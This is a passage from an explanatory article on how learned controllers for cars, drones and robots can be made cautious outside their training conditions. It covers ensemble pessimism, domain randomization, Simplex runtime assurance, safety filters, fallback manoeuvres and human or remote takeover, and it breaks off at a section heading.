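Training can produce caution if the system has a cautious option and its training data contain some hint of the danger. Several methods train an ensemble of models and then choose actions whose lowest score from any member is still acceptable. These methods have worked in small tests and simulators, but they reduce performance somewhat in familiar conditions and fail when all the members make the same mistake.

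Mohammedalamen and colleagues built a simple test. An agent receives a picture of a handwritten digit and can either name one of the ten digits or choose an eleventh option, which represents asking for help. The correct digit earns 1, a wrong digit earns 0, and asking for help always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent receives pictures of clothing. No digit is right for a boot, so the sensible choice is to ask for help. An ordinary agent, which uses one network to predict the reward for each option and picks the highest, asked for help less than 2% of the time.

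### Planning against the worst of 20 predictions

The cautious agent uses an algorithm called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation. In its most risk-averse version, N is 20 and k is 1, and it works as follows:

1. Train 2,000 networks on the digits to predict the reward for every option. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the pictures in a different order.
2. Take the new picture, without any information about rewards, and start with a policy that gives each option some probability.
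3. Draw 20 of the networks, calculate the policy's expected reward according to each, and keep the network that gives the lowest figure.
4. Shift probability towards the options that would have done better than the policy, according to the networks kept so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 20 fresh networks each time, for 100 rounds in all.

For a single picture, the result approximately maximises

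$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{i=1,\dots,20}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r_i(a)\right]$$

where $\hat r_i(a)$ is the reward that network $i$ predicts for option $a$. Nothing in the algorithm marks help as the safe option. But help earned 0.25 on every training picture, so all the networks learn to predict about 0.25 for it whatever the input. Their predictions for the digits depend on the picture, and they disagree about a boot. Whichever digit the policy favours, at least one of the 20 networks is likely to predict a low reward for it.

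| Agent | Asks for help with clothing | Asks for help with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | under 2% | about 1% |
| Worst of 20, planning for all pictures together | 29% | 6% |
| Worst of 20, planning for one picture | 89% | 68% |

The two versions of the cautious agent behave differently because they define "worst" differently in step 3. When the agent plans for thousands of pictures at once, it keeps the network that is worst on average, which may still predict a high reward for calling a particular shirt an 8. When it plans for one picture, it keeps the network that most contradicts the policy on that picture. A robot also faces one situation at a time, but it would have to run the 100 rounds on the spot.

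### Why the ordinary agent did not drift into caution

The ordinary agent's behaviour seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that network outputs drift towards the optimal constant solution on unfamiliar inputs. Each digit is the correct answer for about a tenth of the training pictures, so the optimal constant solution is 0.1 for every digit and 0.25 for help. If the predictions had reached these values, the agent would have asked for help with every item of clothing.

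Kang and colleagues also trained a network to predict rewards, and their system did abstain more as images became stranger. The likeliest reason for the difference is the size of the penalties. Suppose a network predicts a reward of 1 for its favourite answer, and the prediction then moves a fraction $w$ of the way to the constant. In the digit test, help looks better only when

$$1 - 0.9w < 0.25, \quad \text{so } w > 0.83$$

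In the earlier abstention test, a wrong answer lost 4 points, abstaining earned 0 and the constant was −3.5. The condition for abstaining there is $1 - 4.5w < 0$, so $w$ only has to exceed 0.22. A drift of 50% would therefore make that system abstain, while the other would still name digits.

The agent also takes the highest of ten predictions. As Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out, only one digit has to look promising for the agent to guess instead of asking for help. The drift is an average trend, so at least one prediction may stay high on many pictures.

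The type of picture may matter as well. Clothing fills more of the frame than a pen stroke does, which could make the network's features larger instead of smaller. But the ordinary agent asked for help even less often with letters, which are also pen strokes, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. (Letters share shapes with digits, which could keep the signal strong for a different reason.)

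If the size of the penalties is the main reason, designers could make an ordinary agent more cautious by raising the reward for help. With a reward of 0.8, a drift of 22% would be enough to make the agent ask for help in this test too. It would also ask about any familiar digit it had less than an 80% chance of naming correctly.

### Caution without a help button

In a harder version of the test, no option is always safe. Naming the digit $a$ correctly earns $a+1$, and naming it wrongly loses $(a+2)/9$. Guessing 9 therefore wins 10 or loses 1.22, while guessing 0 wins 1 or loses 0.22. A blind guess loses 0.1 on average whichever digit the agent picks, but lower digits have smaller possible gains and losses. The risk-averse agents picked lower digits for clothing than the ordinary agent did. In another version, a signal in the input showed whether help was available, and asking when it wasn't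 carried a heavy penalty. The risk-averse agents asked for help with clothing much more often than the others when it was available, and never when it wasn't.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues then used a toy driving task on a grid, with a two-lane road between two ditches. The car earns 1 point for each square it advances, loses 2 for each ditch square, and loses twice its speed in points for driving over an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When the researchers put obstacles on the road, the ordinary policies still drove at full speed almost all the time. The risk-averse policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some networks in the ensemble had extended the penalty from the ditch to the road, and planning against the worst predictions gave those networks more influence.

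This algorithm wouldn't yet help a car on ice, because it handles only uncertainty about rewards. It assumes the agent knows how its actions affect the world, but ice changes those effects. It also needs a complete table of states, which is possible on a small grid but not on a real road.

### Pessimistic planning on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues applied similar pessimism to imitation learning in a method called robust imitative planning. They trained an ensemble on recorded driving. For a scene $x$ and a possible path $y$, each network $k$ estimates how likely an expert would be to take that path, $q_k(y \mid x)$. Apart from a term that favours paths towards the destination, the worst-case planner chooses

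$$y^* = \arg\max_y\ \min_k\ \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

Suppose three networks give "keep going" scores of −1, −1 and −6, and all three give "slow down" −3. The first network alone would keep going, and so would a planner that averages the scores, because −2.7 is better than −3. A worst-case planner, which uses the lowest score for each action, compares −6 with −3 and slows down.

The researchers trained the planners on demonstrations by an automatic driver in one simulated town. They then tested the planners in a busy town and on hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles, none of which the training town contained. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

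| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Ensemble, most optimistic score | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

The single-network method solved a standard driving test almost perfectly but scored 20% on roundabouts, so such a test can be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar roads. Trusting the most optimistic network did not solve the problem. The worst-case and averaging planners each led on two of the four tasks, with standard errors of up to 23 percentage points, so the worst-case planner was not clearly better. The evidence is therefore stronger for consulting several networks than for assuming the worst case. Even the best planner failed in 58% of the roundabout runs.

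Robust imitative planning leaves a separate controller to carry out the chosen path, and it assumes that this controller knows which commands will do so. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, dealt with changes in how the machine itself responds. They first trained an ensemble in many varied simulators to predict both the next state and the risk of a catastrophe, such as touching the edge of the road. The system didn't know which variant it was in, so the spread of predictions came to reflect that uncertainty. In a new environment, the planner scores each sequence of actions $A$ by

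$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A)$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward and $g$ adds up, over the planned steps, the share of networks that predict a catastrophe. The weight $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. As the system gathers data, it retrains the networks, the predictions narrow, and the caution eases.

One test was a right turn in a simulated car. In training, the car's width varied between 0.05 and 0.10 units. At a width of 0.20, only the cautious system managed the turn. A comparison at 0.15 used the same network weights to plan with and without the penalty. The car clipped the corner without the penalty, but drove more slowly, swung wide and completed the turn when the penalty was included. This is unusually direct evidence of trained caution, because only the penalty differed.

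A variant without catastrophe labels, which rated plans by the worse half of their predicted rewards, was less reliable. On a simulated running robot with a disabled front foot, it scored about 750 points, compared with nearly 1,200 for a planner with no caution and about 1,400 for the version with catastrophe labels. Learning to predict catastrophes requires examples of them. The simulators supplied these in abundance, but Singh's walking recordings had none because they contained no falls.

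Caution also can't give a system an ability it lacks. When the task was to balance a pole much longer than any in training, nearly every method failed in nearly every attempt, and the cautious system only delayed the failure.

### Hedging instead of holding back

LEEP, the ensemble method that Ghosh and colleagues derived from their epistemic POMDP, treats disagreement in almost the opposite way. It trains four policies, each on a different random resample of the training levels, and penalises each one for departing from the combined policy

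$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose three policies each choose left with 95% probability and the fourth chooses right with 90% probability. Averaging would give right a probability of 26%. The formula gives it 49%, so a single policy that differs from the rest is enough to make left and right almost equally likely.

Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP on 200 levels from each of four video games in the Procgen collection. On new levels, it clearly outscored a standard algorithm in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. An ensemble without the disagreement penalty helped less, as did averaging the policies.

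Robust imitative planning avoids a path if even one network scores it badly, whereas LEEP can still choose an action if only one policy gives it a high probability. LEEP's rule suits a maze, where a wrong turn wastes a few seconds and the next attempt may be right. A car that chose at random whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right would be hedging, but it would not be driving cautiously.

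### What domain randomization teaches

Domain randomization changes the training conditions instead of the way the system chooses actions. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which training draws one simulator at random from a family at the start of each episode. If $z$ stands for the simulator's settings and $\mu$ for the distribution that engineers draw them from, training looks for the policy that maximises

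$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\left[J_z(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_z(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward under settings $z$. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists common choices for $z$, including mass, friction, motor strength, delays, sensor noise and outside disturbances. For robots that use cameras, engineers also vary the scene. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height did more for transfer to real robot arms than varying the lighting, background or clutter.

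Randomization can teach a policy to adapt because the policy isn't told the settings but can infer them from their effects. Suppose the road's friction coefficient varies between 0.3 and 1.0 across episodes. If the car briefly requests a deceleration of 4 m/s², it will reach that on a road with a coefficient of 0.8 but only 2.9 m/s² at 0.3. A policy with memory can learn to test the brakes early and adjust. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that hiding the settings may be why such methods generalize well. A policy that can't detect the difference has to compromise, and will usually drive as if the road might be slippery.

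But the policy never learns in training where the range ends. Settings outside $\mu$ contribute nothing to the average, like ice in a dry simulator. Suppose the car meets ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 and its policy responds as it would on the slipperiest road in training. From 50 km/h, the car would allow 33 m to stop, which is right for a coefficient of 0.3. On the ice, it would still be moving at 41 km/h after 33 m. Testing the brakes would have helped the policy detect that the road was slippery, but not that it was outside the training range.

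Recent results on robots support moderate randomization. *GzDRL* (2026) trained policies to balance a pole on a simulated drone, with and without random changes of up to 10% in mass, inertia and motor response. The randomized policy scored slightly lower during training, at 398 points against 428, but averaged 643 against 440 over 1,000 test episodes with varied dynamics. The comparison covers only dynamics that vary as planned, and doesn't show what happens well outside that range.

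*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges on a humanoid robot. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with the narrow range, 0.20 m/s with the chosen one and 0.27 m/s with the wide one. According to the paper, very wide ranges can make a policy conservative even in normal conditions. The narrow range increased the error more than the wide one did, but this result covers only one robot and one measure.

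Engineers can also choose the range from data. The offline method in *Statistical Guarantees* fits $\mu$ to recordings from the real environment, which concentrates training on plausible conditions. But if the recordings were all made in summer, the fitted range will leave out icy conditions.

Training a policy in simulators that closely match reality doesn't guarantee safety. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which one action earns more reward than a safer alternative and stays within a safety limit in every simulator, but slightly exceeds the limit in reality. Training selects the first action because of its higher reward, however the simulators are weighted, and this leaves no margin for even a small modelling error.

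A related method in imitation learning does build in a margin. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, train a drone's policy against the worst distribution of states within a set distance of the expert's path. The expert never visited most of those states, so the method estimates what the expert would have done from how the expert's commands change along the path. This makes small departures from the path less harmful, but the designers still choose the distance.

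### Learning from an expert, and when to ask

Asking for help was easy in the digit test because help was immediate and always earned its reward, but a real robot needs someone who can answer. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains DAgger, a standard method in which the learner acts, an expert labels the states it visited with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. This extends the training envelope to the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. DAgger doesn't include a way to decide when a question is worth asking.

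Filos and colleagues measured disagreement across the ensemble by computing the variance of $\log q_k(y \mid x)$ for each planned path. In measurements taken four seconds before 50 crashes, this variance was a useful warning, but the single-network planner's own likelihood was not. In the adaptive version, the car queries an expert whenever the variance exceeds a threshold, follows the answer and retrains on it. The car succeeded more often in the hardest scenes as it received more demonstrations. The researchers warn that the method needs many demonstrations and that learning new skills may erase earlier ones.

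The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which responds instantly. If a person took 2 to 3 seconds to react, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 28 to 42 m in that time. Asking for help at that speed is safe only if the car also slows down.

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that an expert is rarely available when conditions change, so its method retrains an ensemble on the ensemble's own combined action, giving less weight to members with high uncertainty estimates. In simulated control tasks with shifted, failed or increasingly noisy sensors, the ensemble recovered only if some observations had been randomly hidden during training. The method depends on unreliable members having high uncertainty estimates. If most members are confidently wrong, retraining on their combined action could strengthen the error.

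### What caution costs

Risk aversion also lowers performance in familiar cases. In the digit test where help was only sometimes available, the most risk-averse agent, planning for one picture at a time, named 84% of familiar digits correctly when it could ask for help, and asked for help with another 10%. The version that averaged over its networks named 99% correctly. Zhang and colleagues' cautious planner also did slightly worse than the planners it was compared with in familiar versions of the pole and driving tasks.

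Adding networks makes an ensemble more likely to detect a danger and more likely to reject something safe. Suppose each network independently has a 5% chance of predicting a real danger and a 2% chance of wrongly predicting danger in a safe action. A planner that obeys any single warning would then perform as follows:

| Networks consulted | Misses the real danger | Rejects the safe action |
|---|---|---|
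| 4 | 81% | 8% |
| 20 | 36% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 87% |

Filos and colleagues mention a softer rule that considers a group of the worst predictions instead of only the single worst. A single faulty network is then less able to block everything, but a correct warning from only one network also counts for less.

The table understates missed dangers, because real networks trained on the same data don't err independently. When the cautious agent failed to ask for help with a letter, it was usually one that looks like a digit, such as "o" or "s". The networks all responded to the resemblance in the same way, so even the lowest of the 20 predictions was high.

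The amount of training data has a mixed effect. With only 1% of the digits and slightly noisy rewards, risk aversion produced no extra caution, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help gave a steady reward. With 10%, the link between risk aversion and asking for help was stronger than with the full set. With more data, an ensemble learns which option is safe, but its members may also come to agree on unfamiliar inputs.

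The toy car slowed for obstacles on the road because it had training data on obstacles in ditches. If no training example connects a shiny road with a loss of grip, every network in a driving ensemble may predict a normal stop on black ice. Planning against the worst of those predictions would produce the same late, hard braking as planning against the average.

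## What should a system do when it can no longer trust its own decisions?

A system should stop relying on its policy while a simpler behaviour can still prevent harm. For a car on a quiet street, that usually means slowing down or stopping. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and a car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing, so the best choice depends on the consequences of stopping as well as on how reliable the policy still is.

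### When stopping is the better bet

Suppose a right action gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 100, and stopping loses 1. If the policy is right with probability $p$, acting pays only when

$$p - 100(1 - p) > -1, \quad \text{so } p > \frac{99}{101} \approx 98\%$$

A system that estimates it is right 99.9% of the time expects to gain about 0.9 points by acting, so it acts. If it is right only 60% of the time, it loses 39.4 points on average, while stopping would have lost 1. Choosing the option with the higher expected score is a sound rule, but the system's estimate of its own reliability is wrong.

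The answer depends on how much the system loses by stopping. If it loses $S$ points, acting is better than stopping when $p > (100 - S)/101$. The losses in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Cost of stopping | Possible situation | Reliability needed to act | Better choice at 60% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet street | 98% | Stop |
| 10 | Busy road with an ambulance behind | 89% | Stop |
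| 50 | Railway crossing, no train in sight | 50% | Act |
| 100 | Railway crossing, train approaching | 0% | Act |

At 60% reliability, acting is the better choice when stopping loses more than 39.4 points. The overconfident system acts in every row, so it makes the right choice on the crossing, but for a bad reason.

Slowing down is often better than either stopping or continuing at full speed. A car at 25 km/h has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. If this reduces the penalty for a wrong action from 100 points to 25, the reliability needed to continue falls from 98% to 92%. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to collect evidence.

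All of this requires a value for $p$, and a policy outside its training envelope estimates it poorly. Engineers therefore often make the switch depend on whether a simple fallback could still rescue the machine, which they can check without relying on the policy.

### A simple controller beside the learned one

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, one of a family of methods called runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001, and engineers have since adapted it to aircraft and spacecraft. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it, the policy proposes a command while a backup controller continuously computes a safe alternative. A monitor compares the machine's state with a safety boundary, and the decision logic passes on one of the two commands.

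This arrangement works the same whether the policy's confidence is low or high. Engineers can also retrain the policy without repeating the safety analysis, because the analysis does not depend on what the policy does.

The boundary has to lie well before the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car 0.6 m from a wall at 160 km/h. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller, starting from there, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. For a car at speed $v$ and a distance $d$ from an obstacle, with brakes that can slow it at a rate $a$, the recoverable states are those in which

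$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

At each step, the decision logic predicts the state the policy's command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the system executes the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over from the present state, which is still recoverable because the previous step passed the same check.

A simpler rule checks only the present state, but adds a margin for the fastest change possible within one time step. For example, a car at 50 km/h needs a margin of about 1.9 m if the logic runs ten times a second and the policy could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² between checks.

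Switching to a backup controller too late fails even if that controller is perfect. On dry asphalt, a car at 50 km/h needs about 12 m to stop. If an obstacle is 12 m away and the monitor waits 0.4 seconds for five unusual camera frames in a row before switching, the car hits the obstacle at 34 km/h. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, the car hits it before braking begins.

Engineers may be unable to calculate the boundary in advance for machines more complicated than a braking car. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

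Simulating each manoeuvre also lowers the requirements for the backup controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the backup can be a neural network because the system checks its plans at run time. If a new plan fails the check, the machine can continue with the last plan that passed. The paper proves that this prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

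The backup should differ in design from the driving policy. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants, the main concern about digital controls failing together is a software fault shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A second copy of the driving policy would misjudge ice in the same way as the first.

Simplex reduces performance because the policy can act freely only within the region that engineers can certify. If they calculate this region cautiously, it is small, and the backup interrupts the policy even when it is driving well. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the region for mobile robots by certifying several backup controllers and switching between them. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults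 and when an imitation-trained policy was in control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also recommends Simplex for machines that use large language and vision models, but it is a research agenda without test results.

### A rescue over Arizona

In one well-documented success, a runtime assurance system took over from a human pilot. In May 2016, a student in an F-16 fainted during a tight turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. The instructor's radio calls had no effect. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

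The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this ranking was critical to pilots accepting the system, and one pilot thought that a single needless pull-up would lead others to turn it off. Researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would feel justified. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

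The timing works for an F-16 because its designers knew accurately how the aircraft responds to a pull-up. When a policy has left its training envelope, the backup's performance may be uncertain too, and 1.5 seconds might be too little.

Auto GCAS also depends on correct sensor readings. If its orientation reading were wrong, it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers made automatic recovery switch off whenever a supporting subsystem fails. The pilot loses protection during the failure. Schiaparelli's software, by contrast, continued its landing sequence after calculating that the lander was almost upside down.

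### Altering the command as little as possible

Near the boundary, a Simplex system may switch rapidly between the policy and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators and jolt passengers. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

Another is a safety filter, which changes the policy's command only as much as safety requires. It solves

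$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety constraints}$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command that the policy wants and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the one that the machine carries out. Suppose the policy wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², but the car is safe only if it brakes at 1 m/s² or more. The filter brakes at exactly 1 m/s², where a Simplex switch might brake fully. Sources disagree about how smooth the result is. Hobbs and colleagues say that such filters eliminate chatter, while Jäger and colleagues list chatter among their disadvantages.

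To set the constraints, engineers need to know which states are still safe. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives a general definition:

$$V(x) = \sup_{u}\ \inf_{t}\ \ell(x_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failed ones. For each possible series of commands, the formula takes the lowest value of $\ell$ over the period considered, and $V$ is the highest of these lowest values. If $V$ is positive, some series of commands still avoids failure within that period. A filter can stay inactive until $V$ gets close to zero.

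Many filters act earlier and more gently by limiting how fast the safety margin $h$ may shrink:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - \gamma)\, h_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.08$, the margin can shrink by at most 8% per step, so a margin of 2 m is still at least 1.3 m after five steps. With $\gamma = 0.55$, the same margin could shrink to 4 cm. Both settings keep the margin positive, but the second leaves almost no room for error.

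A safety filter needs a margin because it predicts the next state with a model of the machine, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, its guarantee is void if the real machine deviates significantly from that model. Suppose a filter assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 and, at 50 km/h, brakes fully 15 m before an obstacle. On dry asphalt, the car stops with nearly 3 m to spare. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, it hits the obstacle at 46 km/h.

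Engineers could make the filter assume worst-case friction everywhere. With 30 m of clear road ahead, it would limit the car to 28 km/h instead of 78 km/h, even in summer.

### The racing car and the slippery track

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested a compromise in which the filter becomes more cautious when the policy is in unfamiliar surroundings. In F1TENTH, a simulator for small racing cars, the policy turned laser scans of the track into steering and speed commands. It had trained by reinforcement learning on five tracks with only left-hand corners of at most 85 degrees. The three test tracks included right turns and had corners of up to 135 degrees.

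The filter had three fallback manoeuvres, which all braked to a stop with the wheels straight, at full left or at full right. Its margin $h$ was the clearance that the best of the three would leave. An autoencoder trained on the policy's observations supplied a confidence score, which fell when the autoencoder reconstructed a scan poorly. The value of $\gamma$ fell from 0.55 at full confidence to 0.08 at zero confidence.

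Borquez and Fisac use "ODD" for the conditions in which the filter's model is correct, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The filter assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05. For the tests outside the filter's ODD, they lowered the coefficient to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. The policy was outside its training envelope in both sets of tests because the corners were new. Each method drove 60 laps in each condition.

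| Filter | Crashes inside the ODD | Lap time | Crashes outside the ODD | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | no lap completed |
| Always cautious ($\gamma = 0.08$) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive ($\gamma = 0.55$) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10, and 2 timeouts | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

All three filters prevented every crash while their model was correct. On the slippery track, the permissive filter crashed in a sixth of its laps, while the adjusted filter completed all of its laps.

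The autoencoder could not observe friction, since the track's walls look the same to a laser scanner on any surface. Its score fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those were also the places where low grip made the filter's predictions wrong. The filter therefore became cautious in the right places because two different problems overlapped. Ice on a gentle left-hand bend would probably leave the score high and the filter permissive. Borquez and Fisac acknowledge that adjustment helps outside the ODD only if confidence is low where the filter's model fails.

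Most of the safety benefit did not require a confidence score. The always-cautious filter completed every lap too and was only half a second slower on the slippery track. Its larger margin was evidently enough to cover the friction error, which made stopping distances 75% longer. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, stopping distances would be more than ten times the filter's prediction, and the same margin might not be enough.

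Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary. All the driving was simulated, and even if the laps had been independent, 60 laps without a crash would be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6%.

### Choosing a safe state in advance

A fallback needs to end in a low-risk state. For road vehicles, the planned way of reaching that state is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and it usually means stopping in the lane, pulling over or driving slowly to a better place. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a ground vehicle or a helicopter-like aircraft can come to rest, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle over a clear area, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

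Stopping isn't enough to make a car safe. The Cruise robotaxi caused harm while pulling over, and stalled robotaxis can block a street. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports on proposed US standards intended to keep robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews.

A system should choose its safe state early, as the railway crossing shows. A car can't safely stop on the tracks, so its monitor should treat the crossing as a place where the usual backup doesn't work. The car should enter only if it can get all the way across. If its policy may be unreliable, it should stop before the crossing, where stopping does little harm.

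Fallbacks can also conflict. For example, an aircraft might have to leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, and others that search for a single manoeuvre that satisfies every constraint. The second approach can give better results, but it costs more to develop.

The US Air Force tested a simple fallback of this kind at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2023. King describes the test in *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*, an official release posted that August on DVIDS, the military's media service. Operators launched an Osprey MK III drone and handed control to its autonomous software, which testers had programmed to fly out of a designated airspace. Watchdog software ran between the autonomous software and the drone. Each time the drone was about to cross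 the boundary, the watchdog disengaged the autonomous software and sent the drone to a safe point.

The 20 July flight was the first of five, which totalled 2.7 hours over three days. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Tests Fully Autonomous UAS Control System* describes the first flight test of the same Johns Hopkins University watchdog, on a smaller drone. The Eglin flights are evidence that a watchdog can take over in the air. They are only weak evidence about policies outside their training envelope, because the bad behaviour was scripted and the boundary was a known line on a map, whereas a watchdog for ice would first have to work out where the boundary was.

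### Handing control to a driver

In some automated cars, the fallback is the driver. Researchers measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an analysis of 520 cases, mostly averages from published experiments, in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds, but those drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road.

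A car at 50 km/h travels 275 m in 19.79 seconds. If it brakes at 3 m/s² as soon as it requests a takeover, it slows to 21 km/h in 2.72 seconds. This makes a slow response from the driver much less dangerous, if the road has enough grip.

The average takeover time is also a poor guide to how long drivers need, because some takeovers take much longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations. Giving every driver half a minute wouldn't fully solve this, because drivers may take a very early request to take over for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer.

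Danger can continue after a driver takes over from an automated system. Wang and Zhou examined recordings of drivers taking over from systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

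These figures show that the danger often continued to grow while the driver's braking took effect. They aren't evidence that taking over made things worse, since drivers tend to intervene when a gap is already shrinking. The drivers were supposed to be supervising all along, and in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, they had started to act before the system disengaged. A driver who was watching a film would start to respond later.

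A supervisor also has to recognise that a decision is wrong. Search (2026), the first US Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, the type of uncrewed aircraft that crashed in April 2026, describes this problem in *A Rulebook for Surprises*. On the first live flight of its autonomous software, the aircraft made an inappropriate turn inside its assigned area, and he commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand. That test had an expert on call, but Search argues that in combat an unexpected manoeuvre may be a mistake or a good idea that the operator hasn't thought of, and a fighter pilot may be able to give a command only once every five minutes.

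### Help from a distance

A driverless taxi can ask a remote centre for advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) cites a letter to Congress in which Waymo says that a car contacts an agent when it meets an ambiguous situation, receives advice within seconds and can reject it. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that Tesla's operators can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

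Remote help suits a car that has already stopped or slowed down. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, a Swedish news report, cites Waymo's figure of 250 milliseconds for the signal delay to its agents in the Philippines. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 m in that time, and the agent needs much longer to think. In the Santa Monica collision with a pupil, the remote agent acted after the impact. The NTSB says the agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

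A request for help can also get a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent replied "No", the NTSB reports, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed. The car had responded to its uncertainty as a cautious system should, but the agent it relied on was wrong. In the calculation at the start of this section, an agent's advice to proceed would have to be right more than 98% of the time to be worth following.

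Requests may also come in bursts, because whatever confuses one car often confuses others nearby. If a power cut led 600 cars to request help at once, and each of 70 agents needed 30 seconds per car, the last car would wait about four minutes. These figures are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones. When Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote operations, all of them refused to disclose how often people intervene.

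## How can the failure be found before deployment?

Engineers can find many of these failures before deployment if they test conditions that training left out, judge the results by criteria that training didn't optimise, and check the simulator against real measurements. They can't test every combination of conditions, so even a large test campaign can miss failures that occur only in a narrow range of conditions. New United Nations rules will require makers of driverless vehicles to justify their choice of tests. It is less clear that any rule requires proof that a system's confidence is reliable.

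### Why more of the same tests don't help

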